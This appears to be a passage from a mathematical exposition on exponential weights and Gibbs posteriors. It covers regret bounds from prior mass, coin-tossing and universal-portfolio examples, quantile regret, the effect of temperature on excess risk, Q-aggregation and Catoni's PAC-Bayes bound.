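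(d/η)(1 + ln(cηn/d)).

For fixed d, the bound grows like (d/η) ln n. With d = 10 and c = η = 1, it is 79 after 10,000 rounds and 102 after 100,000. The best tolerance falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 because a longer sequence makes it worth specifying the parameters more precisely. Each tenfold gain in precision adds d ln 10 ≈ 23 to the bound.

If the loss is smooth and the best parameters lie inside the region, the excess loss grows with the square of the error in the parameters. A tolerance of ε then allows errors of order √ε in each parameter, so the prior mass is of order ε^(d/2) and the regret grows like (d/2η) ln n. In some models the mass shrinks more slowly still, with an exponent below d/2.

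Without mixability, the dimension appears under a square root. For convex losses between 0 and 1, setting ε = 1/n and using the best constant η gives a regret of at most 1 + √(nd ln(cn)/2). In the example with d = 10 and c = 1, this bound is about 680 after 10,000 rounds.

### A coin of unknown bias

Coin tossing is simple enough to compare the bound with the exact regret. Each hypothesis is a probability of heads θ between 0 and 1, the loss is logarithmic, and η = 1. If k of the n tosses are heads, θ gives the sequence probability θ^k(1 − θ)^(n−k). Under a uniform prior, the mixture gives it the average of this quantity over θ, which is

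Z = 1/((n + 1) C(n, k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of n. The best hypothesis in hindsight is θ = k/n, so the regret is

ln(n + 1) + ln[C(n, k)(k/n)^k(1 − k/n)^(n−k)].

The square brackets contain the probability of exactly k heads in n tosses of a coin with bias k/n. Since a probability is at most 1, the second term is at most zero and the regret is at most ln(n + 1). For n = 1000, the regret is 6.91 if all tosses land the same way and 3.23 if half are heads.

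The difference comes from the shape of the loss near the best θ. When half the tosses are heads, the best θ is in the middle of the interval and the excess loss per toss is about 2(θ − 1/2)². The prior mass of A_ε is then about √(2ε), so the regret grows like ½ ln n. When every toss is heads, the best θ is at the boundary and the excess loss per toss is −ln θ, or about 1 − θ. The mass is then about ε, so the regret grows like ln n.

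After t tosses, the mixture under the uniform prior predicts heads with probability (heads + 1)/(t + 2). *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) traces this rule to Laplace and calls it one of the earliest examples of Bayesian inference. Krichevsky and Trofimov later proposed adding 1/2 to each count instead of 1. Their rule is the mixture under the Jeffreys prior. The density of this prior is 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))), where π is the number 3.14…, and it is highest near 0 and 1. Bhatt and Kim (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information*, give closed formulas for both mixtures, which lead to the exact values in the table.

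| Heads in 1000 tosses | Uniform prior, bound from prior mass | Uniform prior, exact regret | Jeffreys prior, exact regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1000 | 7.91 | 6.91 | 4.03 |
| 100 or 900 | 4.46 | 3.74 | 3.68 |
| 500 | 3.95 | 3.23 | 3.68 |

The bound from prior mass is too high by 0.7 to 1, partly because it treats every member of A_ε as being as bad as the worst one. The Jeffreys prior makes the regret nearly the same for all sequences. Near the ends of the interval, its mass within ε of the best hypothesis is of order √ε, so the regret there also grows like ½ ln n. Around θ = 1/2, its density is 2/π ≈ 0.64 times that of the uniform prior, so the regret is higher by ln(π/2) ≈ 0.45. The uniform prior has the lower regret when the share of heads is between about 11% and 89%.

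No method can do much better than the Jeffreys prior in the worst case. If a learner's regret never exceeds r, it gives every sequence at least exp(−r) times that sequence's probability under the best θ for it. The learner's probabilities add up to one, so r is at least the logarithm of the sum of those best probabilities over all sequences. For n = 1000 the sum is about 40.3, so no learner can guarantee a regret below about 3.70, while the Jeffreys prior's worst-case regret is 4.03. According to *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* (2022), the difference tends to a constant as n grows, but its share of the total regret falls very slowly, so it still matters at realistic sequence lengths.

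### Prior mass and covering numbers

Statistical learning theory more often measures an infinite class by its covering number N(ε), the least number of balls of radius ε needed to cover it. The distance between two hypotheses here is the largest possible difference between their losses in one round. A learner can put a uniform prior on the N(ε) centres of a smallest cover. Some centre is within ε of the best hypothesis and has prior probability 1/N(ε), so the regret is at most nε + ln N(ε)/η. A bound based on prior mass can therefore always be at least as good as one based on a cover.

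A packing argument gives the converse for the worst hypothesis. If a prior gives every ball of radius ε a mass of at least m, then at most 1/m hypotheses can all be more than 2ε apart, because the balls of radius ε around them do not overlap. In a largest such set, every other hypothesis is within 2ε of a member, since otherwise it could be added. The set is therefore a cover of radius 2ε, so N(2ε) ≤ 1/m. It follows that under any prior, some ball of radius ε has a mass of at most about 1/N(2ε). Li and Xu (2026) state this equivalence up to constants in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. They call the logarithm of one over the mass of a ball the pointwise dimension of the hypothesis at its centre.

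The equivalence concerns only the worst hypothesis, and a non-uniform prior can make the regret against others much smaller. For the coin, a learner might give θ = 1/2 a prior probability of one half and spread the other half uniformly. The regret against a fair coin is then at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69, however long the sequence. The regret against any other bias rises by at most the same amount. A covering number has one value for the whole class, so it cannot reflect the choice of prior.

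A prior on the centres of a cover also fixes one scale. If the nearest centre is worse than the best hypothesis by ε per round, the regret eventually grows like nε. A continuous prior gives mass to every neighbourhood, so the useful scale can shrink as n grows.

Building a cover can require information that the learner lacks. Bhatt and Kim study yes-or-no outcomes where an unknown function g sorts inputs into two groups, each with its own unknown probability of a yes. The class of possible functions has Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the functions can sort in every possible way. If the learner knows the distribution of the inputs, it can choose about (e⁴n)^d functions such that every g disagrees with at least one of them with probability at most 1/n. With a uniform prior on these functions, Bhatt and Kim bound the expected regret by (d + 8) log₂(e⁴n) +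 6 bits. If the learner doesn't know the distribution, the explicit method in their paper has a bound of order √(dn) log n, although non-constructive proofs had already shown that order d log n is possible.

### Universal portfolios

In 1991 Thomas Cover applied a mixture over a continuum of hypotheses to investment. Each hypothesis is a constantly rebalanced portfolio, in which the investor trades every day to restore a fixed fraction of wealth in each of K assets. Rebalancing can be profitable even when no asset rises in the long run. In an example from Orabona, one asset keeps its price while the other alternately halves and doubles. Holding either asset yields nothing over each two-day cycle, but an investor who splits wealth equally between them each day gains 12.5%.

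The loss is minus the logarithm of the day's growth factor, so exp(−loss) is the growth factor. Because this factor is linear in the shares, the loss is exp-concave with η = 1, and the loss of a learner who invests in the weighted average portfolio equals the mix loss. The learner's final wealth is the average, under the prior, of the final wealth of all constantly rebalanced portfolios.

To bound the regret under a uniform prior, let A contain the portfolios that put a fraction 1 − s of the money into the best portfolio and the remaining s into an arbitrary one. A is a copy of the whole set of portfolios, shrunk by the factor s. The shares must add up to one, so the set has d = K − 1 dimensions and A has prior mass s^d. Even if the arbitrary part loses everything, a portfolio in A grows each day by at least 1 − s times the growth factor of the best one. Hence

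regret ≤ n ln(1/(1 − s)) + d ln(1/s).

With s = d/(n + d), the first term is at most d and the total is at most d(1 + ln(1 + n/d)). Orabona proves the same bound, divided by η, for any exp-concave loss and a uniform prior on a bounded convex set. The proof does not assume a limit on how steeply the loss changes, which matters here because a portfolio's loss is infinite if all its money is in an asset that becomes worthless.

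The regret is largest in markets where all assets but one become worthless each day. With two assets, such a market amounts to a sequence of coin tosses, so the bounds are again ln(n + 1) for the uniform prior and about ½ ln(πn) for the counterpart of the Jeffreys prior, the Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1/2. With three assets and 1000 days, the shrinking argument gives a bound of 14.4 for the uniform prior, and the exact worst case is 13.1. The Dirichlet prior reduces the worst case to ln(2n + 1) ≈ 7.6, which guarantees at least 1/2001 of the best portfolio's final wealth. Both methods integrate over all portfolios at each step, and according to Orabona the computation required grows very quickly with n and K.

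*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) uses the three-asset version to detect a change in the source of the data. A bettor's growing wealth is the evidence of a change, and the method mixes portfolios that start at every possible round. If the change comes at round s, the logarithm of the wealth falls short of that of the best fixed strategy from that round onwards by at most the logarithmic regret plus ln(1/π_s), where π_s is the prior probability of starting at s.

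### Many good hypotheses in a finite class

The restricted prior is also useful for finite classes with many similar members. Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu (2009), in *A Parameter-free Hedging Algorithm*, consider tracking a moving object, where each hypothesis is a possible path and many paths nearly coincide. They rank the N hypotheses from lowest to highest total loss and compare the learner with the hypothesis at position qN, for a fraction q between 0 and 1. The learner's total loss minus that hypothesis's total loss is the regret to the top q-quantile. Under a uniform prior, the top fraction has prior mass q, so ln(1/q) replaces ln N.

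For mixable losses, η does not depend on q, and the bound ln(1/q)/η holds for every q at once, as *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts* (2014) points out. For bounded convex losses, the best η depends on q. With that η, exponential weights have a regret of at most √(n ln(1/q)/2). For a million hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 263 against the single best hypothesis and 152 against the top 1%. Using the η for the single best hypothesis raises the bound against the top 1% to 175, and using the η for the top 1% raises the bound against the single best hypothesis to 303. *Minimax Optimal Quantile and Semi-Adversarial Regret via Root-Logarithmic Regularizers* (2021) proves a lower bound with the same leading term, √(n ln(1/q)/2), so no method can improve on this rate.

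Chaudhuri and colleagues proposed NormalHedge, an algorithm that does not need q or η. It gives zero weight to any hypothesis with a higher total loss than the learner, and weights the others by a function that grows like the exponential of the squared regret. Its bound is of order √(n ln(1/q)) + ln²N for all q simultaneously. In one experiment, Chaudhuri and colleagues made identical copies of 126 distinct hypotheses and ran 32,768 rounds. Copying does not change the prior mass of each group, so exponential weights with a fixed η would predict as before. NormalHedge was also unaffected, but two established methods that set their parameters from N did worse as the number of copies grew, except when only one distinct hypothesis was good.

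Koolen and van Erven (2015), in *Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games*, replace the number of rounds with a measure of how much the losses vary. For a hypothesis h, let R(h) here stand for the learner's regret against h, and let V(h) be the sum over rounds of the squared difference between the learner's loss and that of h. Their method, Squint, keeps the prior average of exp(ηR(h) − η²V(h)) at or below 1. Dropping the hypotheses outside a set A and applying Jensen's inequality to the rest gives

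R_A ≤ ηV_A + ln(1/π(A))/η,

where R_A and V_A are averages over A under the restricted prior. With the best η, the right-hand side is 2√(V_A ln(1/π(A))). If the weights settle on one clearly superior hypothesis, V stops growing and so does the regret.

The learner does not know the best η here either, so Koolen and van Erven also put a prior on the learning rate and average over it. The proof then needs enough prior mass near the best η as well as near the best hypotheses. A suitable prior on η adds only a term of order ln ln n to ln(1/π(A)). NormalHedge is closely related to this method. Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, show that averaging the exponential function over all real learning rates with equal weight produces the squared exponent of a NormalHedge variant. They prove that this variant's regret to the top q-quantile is of order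 √(V ln(V/q)) once V exceeds ln N, where V is a single measure of variation shared by all hypotheses.

### Classes without a finite dimension

Some classes are too large to have a finite d. If ln(1/π(A_ε)) grows like ε^(−p) as ε shrinks, the bound for constant η is of order nε + ε^(−p). The two terms are equal at ε = n^(−1/(1+p)), where each is n^(p/(1+p)). This grows much faster than ln n, but the regret per round still tends to zero.

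The non-increasing densities studied by Hore and colleagues are such a class. Their learner mixes step-shaped densities with at most k steps, where k is chosen in the proof. For densities between a and b, let V = ln(b/a). Merging steps whose logarithmic heights differ by less than V/k leaves at most k steps and raises the total logarithmic loss by at most 2nV/k. Rounding the positions and heights to a fine grid raises it only slightly more. A density with at most k steps is determined by at most 2(k − 1) numbers, each from a grid whose size is a power of n, so the logarithm of the number of step densities is of order k ln n. The regret is therefore at most of order n/k + k ln n. The two terms balance at k = √(n/ln n), which gives the rate of √(n ln n) stated earlier. Apart from the logarithm, this is the case p = 1.

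The grid is far too large to use directly. With n = 1000, k = 12 and a grid spacing of n^(−3), the proof allows for about 10^198 densities. The logarithm of that number is 456, which is almost half a unit of regret per observation. Hore and colleagues instead ran their simulations of 1000 observations with a small collection of densities that had two to four breakpoints on a coarse grid. The mixture typically had smaller regret than a method that refitted the most likely non-increasing density after each observation, and it adapted faster when the source changed after 200 observations.

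If the observations are independent draws from a non-increasing density between a and b, the expected excess loss over that density is only of order n^(1/3), which is essentially optimal. The improvement has the same cause as the halving of d in the smooth case. When the source is in the class, a density at distance δ from it has an expected excess loss of order δ² per observation. The logarithm of the number of densities needed to come within δ of every member of the class is of order 1/δ. Balancing nδ² against 1/δ gives δ = n^(−1/3) and a total of n^(1/3). A similar balance determines the contraction rates of Bayesian posteriors.

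## When does low regret mean low error on new data?

To draw conclusions about new data from regret bounds, we now assume the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. The learner's excess risk is its risk minus the lowest risk in the class. Excess risk depends on the random sample, so a guarantee can bound either its expected value or its size on nearly all samples. For exponential weights, these two kinds of guarantee differ greatly.

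### Averaging the predictors from all rounds

Suppose that an online learner goes through n + 1 examples. Let f_t be its predictor in round t, which depends only on the first t − 1 examples. Since example t is independent of f_t, the learner's expected loss in round t is the expected risk of f_t. Adding up the rounds gives

E[R(f_1) + … + R(f_{n+1})] = E[total loss of the learner].

For a mixable loss, the total loss is at most L(h) + ln(1/π(h))/η for every h, and the expected value of L(h) is (n + 1)R(h). Dividing by n + 1 shows that the expected risks of the predictors are on average at most

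R(h) + ln(1/π(h))/(η(n + 1)).

The learner can now predict with the plain average of f_1, …, f_{n+1}. If the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality shows that the risk of this average is at most the average risk of its members. The last member uses only n examples, so a sample of size n is enough. This argument is called online-to-batch conversion. For exponential weights, the resulting method is the progressive mixture. *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule* (Audibert, 2007) traces it to Catoni.

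With squared loss on [0, 1], the weighted average allows η = 1/2, so the expected excess risk for M equally weighted hypotheses is at most 2 ln M/(n + 1). With M = 100 and n = 1000, this is 0.0092. Vovk's substitution rule allows η = 2, which reduces the bound to 0.0023. For convex losses in [0, 1] that lack curvature, the same argument gives only √(ln M/(2(n + 1))) ≈ 0.048. Audibert proves that, for squared loss and several other curved losses, no method can beat the order (ln M)/n on every distribution.

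The progressive mixture weights all its predictors equally, even though the first is the prior average and the second has seen only one example. It would be simpler to use only the last predictor, f_{n+1}, which is the weighted average under the Gibbs posterior for all n examples, but a regret bound limits the sum of the losses, not the loss in any particular round. If the expected risk never rose as the sample grew, f_{n+1} would be at least as good as the predictors are on average, but the regret bound does not imply this.

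### Why a low temperature fails

Lecué and Mendelson (2013), in *On the optimality of the aggregate with exponential weights for low temperatures*, showed that the final weighted average can indeed do much worse when the temperature T = 1/η is low. Two hypotheses are enough. The correct answer is always 0, and the input is +1 with probability 1/2 − 1/√n and −1 otherwise. One hypothesis predicts 1 on the input +1 and 0 on −1, and the other does the reverse. The first is better, by 2/√n in squared risk. If the learner gives it weight w, the excess risk is

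2(1 − w)/√n − w(1 − w).

The first term comes from the weight on the worse hypothesis. The second is the variance of the predictions, the amount by which averaging them reduces squared loss.

Let D be the number of mistakes by the worse hypothesis minus the number by the better one. Its mean is 2√n and its standard deviation is about √n, so the worse hypothesis has the lower training error in about 2.3% of samples. At a temperature close to zero, the hypothesis with the lower training error gets all the weight, so averaging doesn't help. The expected excess risk is then about 0.023 × 2/√n ≈ 0.046/√n. For a million examples this is 0.000046, over thirty times the progressive mixture's bound of 0.0000014.

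A higher temperature helps because it leaves weight on both hypotheses when they perform almost equally well on the sample. Such near ties have a probability of order T/√n, but keeping weight on both hypotheses can then reduce the risk by up to 1/4, so the contribution of near ties is of the same order as the loss from picking the worse hypothesis. For large n and T around 1 or higher, the expected excess risk in this example is roughly (0.046 − 0.054T)/√n, which is negative above T ≈ 0.84. If the difference in risk is g/√n instead of 2/√n, the threshold rises towards 1 as g grows, so no fixed temperature below 1 achieves the 1/n rate in every case.

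Results can be worse for larger classes. Lecué and Mendelson construct a case with about √(n ln n) hypotheses and a low temperature in which almost all the weight falls on one bad hypothesis with probability tending to one. They left open whether a sufficiently high constant temperature always gives an expected excess risk of order (ln M)/n. Earlier positive results for the final average with random inputs required a Bernstein condition, which limits the variance of the excess loss.

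### The leave-one-out proof

In July 2026, Høgsgaard and colleagues proved that it does. For squared loss with predictions and answers in [0, b], a uniform prior on M hypotheses and any T ≥ 4b², the final weighted average has an expected excess risk of at most

T ln M/(n + 1).

With b = 1, T = 4, M = 100 and n = 1000, the bound is 4 × 4.605/1001 ≈ 0.018. Høgsgaard and colleagues credit conversations with ChatGPT 5.5 for the proof idea.

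The proof starts with n + 1 examples and compares the weights before and after removing one of them. Let ρ be the Gibbs posterior for all n + 1 examples. Removing example i takes its loss out of the exponent, so the new weights are

ρ^(−i)(h) ∝ ρ(h) exp(ℓ_i(h)/T).

This tilts the weights towards the hypotheses that did badly on example i, which is the very example that the reduced learner must now predict. The central step is the tilting inequality, which limits the damage:

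loss of the ρ^(−i)-average prediction on example i ≤ ρ[ℓ_i].

The right-hand side is the average of the individual losses under the original weights. Averaging the predictions instead gives a lower loss, and at a high enough temperature the tilt cannot raise it back to the right-hand side. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight and miss the answer by 0 and 1, so their average loss is 0.5. At T = 4, the tilt raises the weight of the wrong hypothesis to 0.56, and the combined prediction has a loss of 0.32. At T = 0.5, the weight rises to 0.88 and the loss to 0.78, so the inequality fails.

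For squared loss, the proof of the inequality is short. Let V be the absolute error of a hypothesis drawn from ρ, and let s be the square root of the average of V². For T ≥ 4b², the function

φ(v) = exp(v²/T)/(v + s)

does not increase on [0, b], because the sign of its derivative is that of 2v(v + s)/T − 1. Whether v is above or below s, it follows that

(v − s) exp(v²/T) = (v² − s²)φ(v) ≤ (v² − s²)φ(s).

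The right-hand side averages to zero under ρ by the definition of s, so the average of V under the tilted weights is at most s. The error of the combined prediction is no larger than this average, and squaring gives the tilting inequality.

Next we add up the inequality over all n + 1 examples. The right-hand sides add up to ρ[L], and the variational formula limits this to the smallest total loss plus T ln M. Hence, on every fixed set of n + 1 examples, the leave-one-out losses add up to at most

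min L(h) + T ln M.

Only the last step uses randomness. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint distribution. Training on n examples and testing on the remaining one therefore gives the same expected loss whichever example is left out, and this loss equals the learner's expected risk. The expected value of the smallest total loss is at most (n + 1) times the lowest risk. Dividing by n + 1 completes the proof.

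A cruder argument would apply Jensen's inequality to the tilted weights and bound the tilt by its largest possible factor, exp(b²/T). This factor would multiply the risk of the best hypothesis. At T = 4 and b = 1 the factor is 1.28, so if that risk were 0.2, the bound would exceed the risk by at least 0.056, however large the sample.

The theorem also covers other losses that are bounded by B, change at most K times as fast as the prediction and have a second derivative of at least μ. The condition on the temperature T is then (K²/T) exp(B/T) ≤ μ/2. For squared loss on [0, 1], T must be at least about 4.9 to meet this condition, which is slightly more than the direct proof requires.

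### Other priors

Høgsgaard and colleagues state their theorem for a uniform prior, but the proof appears to extend to any prior. The tilting inequality holds for arbitrary starting weights, and exchangeability does not involve the prior at all. Only the variational step uses ln M. Its general form is

ρ[L] ≤ ρ′[L] + T KL(ρ′‖π) for every distribution ρ′.

If ρ′ does not depend on the sample, the expected value of ρ′[L] is (n + 1)ρ′[R]. The expected risk of the final weighted average is therefore at most ρ′[R] + T KL(ρ′‖π)/(n + 1). Now let A_ε contain the hypotheses whose risk is within ε of the lowest, and let ρ′ be the prior restricted to A_ε. Then

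expected excess risk ≤ ε + T ln(1/π(A_ε))/(n + 1).

This extension is an inference from the published proof, not a theorem in the paper. With it, the bound for infinite classes would depend on prior mass in the same way as the regret bounds do. Ties for the best hypothesis would lower the bound, as they do for regret. If 10 of the 100 hypotheses in the example shared the lowest risk, the bound would fall from 0.018 to 0.009.

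### Which temperatures work

The bound grows in proportion to T, and so can the error. Høgsgaard and colleagues take one perfect hypothesis and M − 1 copies of a slightly worse one. The copies start with nearly all the prior mass, and together they outweigh the perfect hypothesis until their accumulated loss exceeds T ln(M − 1). If each copy has a risk just below T ln(M − 1)/n, they still outweigh it after n examples. For M = 100, n = 1000 and T = 4, the best choice of risk for the copies gives an excess risk of about 0.008 on every sample, compared with the guarantee of 0.018. The ratio of the two tends to 1 as M grows.

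The table collects the results for squared loss on [0, 1] in the least favourable cases, where c is a constant.

| Temperature T | Expected excess risk | Excess risk on unfavourable samples |
|---|---|---|
| Below a small constant | At least of order 1/√n | At least of order 1/√n |
| Constant, 4 or more | At most T ln M/(n + 1) | At least of order 1/√n |
| Growing with n, up to c√n/ln n | At least of order T ln M/n | At least of order 1/√n |
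| Above c√n/ln n | At least 1/(4√n) | At least 1/(4√n), on every sample |

In the first three rows, the probability of an unfavourable sample does not shrink as n grows. In the last row, the number of hypotheses must grow like a power of n. The behaviour of the expected excess risk between the small constant and 4 is still unsettled.

### Good on average, bad on some samples

According to the last column, no temperature gives a rate of (ln M)/n on nearly all samples. This is compatible with the bound on the expected value because a weighted average can have a lower risk than every hypothesis in the class, which makes its excess risk negative. Large negative values can then offset bad samples in the mean. If excess risk were never negative, Markov's inequality would imply that it rarely exceeds a large multiple of its mean.

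In the two-hypothesis case, with a million examples and T = 4, the theorem limits the expected excess risk to 0.0000028. But in about 2.3% of samples, the worse hypothesis has made fewer mistakes, usually hundreds fewer, and receives practically all the weight. The excess risk is then 0.002, about 700 times the bound. Rare near ties, where the excess risk is close to −1/4, offset these samples in the expectation.

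The progressive mixture has the same weakness. Audibert considers two constant predictions and answers that slightly favour one of them. The difference between their total losses moves up and down like a random walk. With a small probability, the walk moves to the wrong side early and stays there until round n, so nearly all the averaged predictors favour the worse hypothesis. For suitable small probabilities δ, the excess risk is then at least of order √(ln(1/δ)/n). With squared loss on [0, 1], online-to-batch conversion limits it to

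2 ln M/(n + 1) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n + 1))

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For M = 100, n = 1000 and a probability of 95%, the second term is 0.086 and the first only 0.009. A user who must hold reserves against losses, as a bank does in one of Audibert's examples, needs to know about the second term.

### Q-aggregation

The variational formula suggests a remedy. The sum that the Gibbs posterior minimises ignores the benefit of averaging, so nearly all the weight goes to the apparent winner even when a mixture would do better. Dai, Rigollet and Zhang (2012), in *Deviation optimal learning using greedy Q-aggregation*, extended a method of Rigollet that corrects this. Let f_ρ be the weighted average prediction under ρ. Q-aggregation chooses ρ to minimise

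(1 − ν) r(f_ρ) + ν ρ[r] + (T/n) Σ ρ(h) ln(1/π(h)),

where ν lies between 0 and 1. The first term is the training error of the combined predictor itself. With squared loss it equals ρ[r] minus the variance of the predictions, so the criterion favours mixtures of hypotheses that disagree. With ν = 1 and the KL divergence as the penalty, the solution would be the Gibbs posterior again.

In the two-hypothesis example with a uniform prior and ν = 1/2, the minimum is at w = 1/2 + D/n. With a million examples, D is almost always between −3,000 and 7,000, so w stays within 0.01 of 1/2 even when the worse hypothesis has made fewer mistakes. The risk is about 1/4, half that of the better hypothesis.

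Lecué and Rigollet (2014), in *Optimal learning with Q-aggregation*, prove a general guarantee for random inputs and bounded predictions. It requires a loss with curvature and limited slope, and a sufficiently large constant T. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most

min over h of { R(h) + T ln(1/π(h))/n } + 2T ln(1/δ)/n.

Without the last term, the bound holds for the expected risk. Both the prior's contribution and the allowance for unlucky samples now shrink like 1/n, but the constants are large. For squared loss on an interval of length 1 and ν = 1/2, the theorem requires T > 80, so with M = 100 and n = 1000 the bound on even the expected excess risk is about 0.37 at best.

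Under a uniform prior the penalty is the same for every ρ, so the user does not need to choose T. The minimisation is convex for convex losses, and Dai and colleagues also give a greedy algorithm that adds at most one hypothesis per step. With fixed inputs, two steps are enough for the optimal rate, although further steps improve the constant.

### When the inputs are fixed

In a designed experiment, a researcher chooses the inputs x_1, …, x_n, observes Y_i = f(x_i) + noise, and wants to recover the values f(x_i). The error of an estimate is its average squared distance from f at those inputs. The progressive mixture makes little sense here because the observations do not all have the same distribution.

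For the final weighted average, Dalalyan and Tsybakov (2008), in *Aggregation by exponential weighting, sharp PAC-Bayesian bounds and sparsity*, had already proved a bound with a general prior. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and T ≥ 4σ², the expected error is at most

ρ[error] + T KL(ρ‖π)/n for every fixed distribution ρ.

Unlike the theorem for random inputs, this result does not require bounded predictions. The proof uses Stein's identity to estimate the error as the training error plus a correction for how strongly each fitted value responds to its own observation. For exponential weights, this response is 2/T times the variance of the predictions at that input. The correction is therefore 4σ²V/T, where V is the average variance over the inputs. Averaging the predictions lowers the training error by V, which is at least as large as the correction when T ≥ 4σ². The variational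 formula then completes the proof. The leave-one-out proof also needs a temperature high enough for the gain from averaging to offset the effect of each observation on its own prediction.

The argument extends to some other noise distributions, such as uniform noise, but not to noise that takes only the values +1 and −1. Dalalyan and Tsybakov treat further cases by other methods and apply the bound to priors that favour sparse models. With Gaussian noise, Dai and colleagues show that the final average can still have excess error of at least σ²/(4√n) with probability 0.06 at any temperature, when M is at least 8√n. Q-aggregation with ν = 1/2 and T = 4σ² avoids this.

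### Choosing one hypothesis instead of averaging

The fast rates above depend on averaging. Audibert proves that any method that must return a member of the class has an expected excess risk of order √((ln M)/n) for some distribution, even under squared loss. The problem can be easier when the best member of the class has a small loss, as is also true for regret.

In November 2026, Gao and Qian (2026), in *A Minimax Optimal Leave One Out Bound for Bounded Losses*, determined the best possible leave-one-out guarantee under this restriction. The learner knows all n inputs and, for each hidden answer, must choose one of the M hypotheses' predictions. The loss is any continuous, non-decreasing function of the absolute error that starts at 0 and has a maximum of B. It need not be convex. If the best hypothesis has an average loss of r* on the sample, the smallest excess that a rule can guarantee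 is of order

√(B r* (ln M)/n) + B (ln M)/n,

or B if that is smaller. The rate is therefore (ln M)/n when r* is close to zero and √((ln M)/n) otherwise. Randomising does not improve it.

The upper bound again starts from exponential weights, which control the average loss of a random draw. Gao and Qian replace the draws with fixed choices, which they must coordinate across all the hidden answers so that the rounding errors nearly cancel. They do this with a recent solution of the Komlós conjecture, which concerns choosing plus and minus signs for a set of short vectors so that every coordinate of their sum stays small. The constant in the upper bound is 2^15, so for M = 100 it gives no guarantee with fewer than about 150,000 examples, even if one hypothesis is perfect.

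### Bounding the gap for any learner

Online-to-batch conversion requires an online learner that someone actually runs. Lugosi and Neu (2023), in *Online-to-PAC Conversions*, use an imaginary one to bound the gap between risk and training error for any learning method. In round t, the imaginary player chooses a distribution p_t over hypotheses before seeing example t, and hypothesis h has the cost

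c_t(h) = ℓ_t(h) − R(h).

Let ρ be the distribution from which the actual method draws its hypothesis after seeing the whole sample. The costs under ρ average to ρ[r] − ρ[R]. Adding and subtracting the player's costs gives

ρ[R] − ρ[r] = (regret of the player against ρ)/n − (1/n) Σ p_t[c_t].

Every hypothesis has an expected cost of zero on a new example, so no strategy can make the player's expected cost anything but zero. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality for such sums limits the last term to √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. The regret bound holds for every sequence and every ρ, including one that depends on the sample. If the player uses exponential weights with prior π and a fixed η, it follows that, for all ρ at once,

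ρ[R] ≤ ρ[r] + KL(ρ‖π)/(ηn) + η/2 + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This is a PAC-Bayes bound. The player may know the true distribution of the data, because the player exists only in the proof. The right-hand side still contains no unknown risk, so a learner can calculate it from the training sample.

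## How can the training sample itself certify the error?

Practitioners usually certify a predictor by testing it on examples held out from training. *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of data typically reserved for this at 10 to 35%. A PAC-Bayes bound needs no separate test set. The learner trains on all n examples and then calculates a certificate, an upper limit on its risk, from its training error and the KL divergence between its final weights and the prior. The certificate is correct with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, for a δ the user chooses. The basic bounds assume losses between 0 and 1 and examples drawn independently from one distribution.

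### Sharing out the failure probability

The simplest certificate covers a countable list of hypotheses. For a single hypothesis h chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that R(h) exceeds r(h) by more than s to exp(−2ns²). The learner can divide the total failure probability δ among the hypotheses in proportion to the prior, so that h may fail with probability π(h)δ. Solving exp(−2ns²) = π(h)δ for s shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

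R(h) ≤ r(h) + √((ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)) for every h at once.

McAllester started from this result, and Holland (2019) reproduces the proof in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails*. In an example from Alquier, the best of 100 equally weighted classifiers has a training error of 0.26 on 1000 examples. At δ = 0.05, the certified upper bound on its true error is 0.322.

Because the inequality covers the whole list, the learner doesn't have to find the best hypothesis. McAllester points out that the certificate remains valid after an incomplete search, whereas the regret guarantees require the learner to track every hypothesis that does well. But like the regret bounds for single hypotheses, the inequality is useless under a continuous prior. Catoni's bound avoids this problem by certifying distributions over hypotheses.

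### Catoni's bound

The proof begins with a fixed hypothesis h. Hoeffding's lemma, applied to its n independent losses, gives

E[exp(ηn(R(h) − r(h)))] ≤ exp(η²n/8),

where E is the average over samples. The same limit holds if we also average over the prior. Since π does not depend on the sample, the two averages can change places:

E[π[exp(ηn(R − r))]] ≤ exp(η²n/8).

For each sample, the quantity inside E is now a single positive number. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

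ln π[exp(ηn(R − r))] ≤ η²n/8 + ln(1/δ).

The last step, called a change of measure, replaces the prior with the learner's own distribution. The variational formula, with ηn(R − r) in place of −ηL, implies that for every ρ

ηn(ρ[R] − ρ[r]) − KL(ρ‖π) ≤ ln π[exp(ηn(R − r))].

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by ηn gives Catoni's bound:

ρ[R] ≤ ρ[r] + η/8 + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(ηn) for all ρ at once.

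The only probabilistic step in the proof is Markov's inequality, which does not involve ρ. On any sample where the resulting inequality holds, the bound is correct for every ρ, including one the learner chose after studying the data.

For a given divergence, the best η makes the last two terms equal, and their sum is then √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). If ρ puts all its weight on one hypothesis, this is McAllester's bound for countable classes. Lugosi and Neu's argument with an imaginary online player gives a bound of the same form with larger constants.

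### The Gibbs posterior minimises the certificate

Only ρ[r] + KL(ρ‖π)/(ηn) depends on ρ, and this is 1/n times the sum in the variational formula. The Gibbs posterior ρ_η therefore has the lowest certificate of all distributions, namely

−(1/(ηn)) ln ∫ exp(−ηL) dπ + η/8 + ln(1/δ)/(ηn).

A learner who sets out only to minimise Catoni's bound thus arrives at exponential weights.

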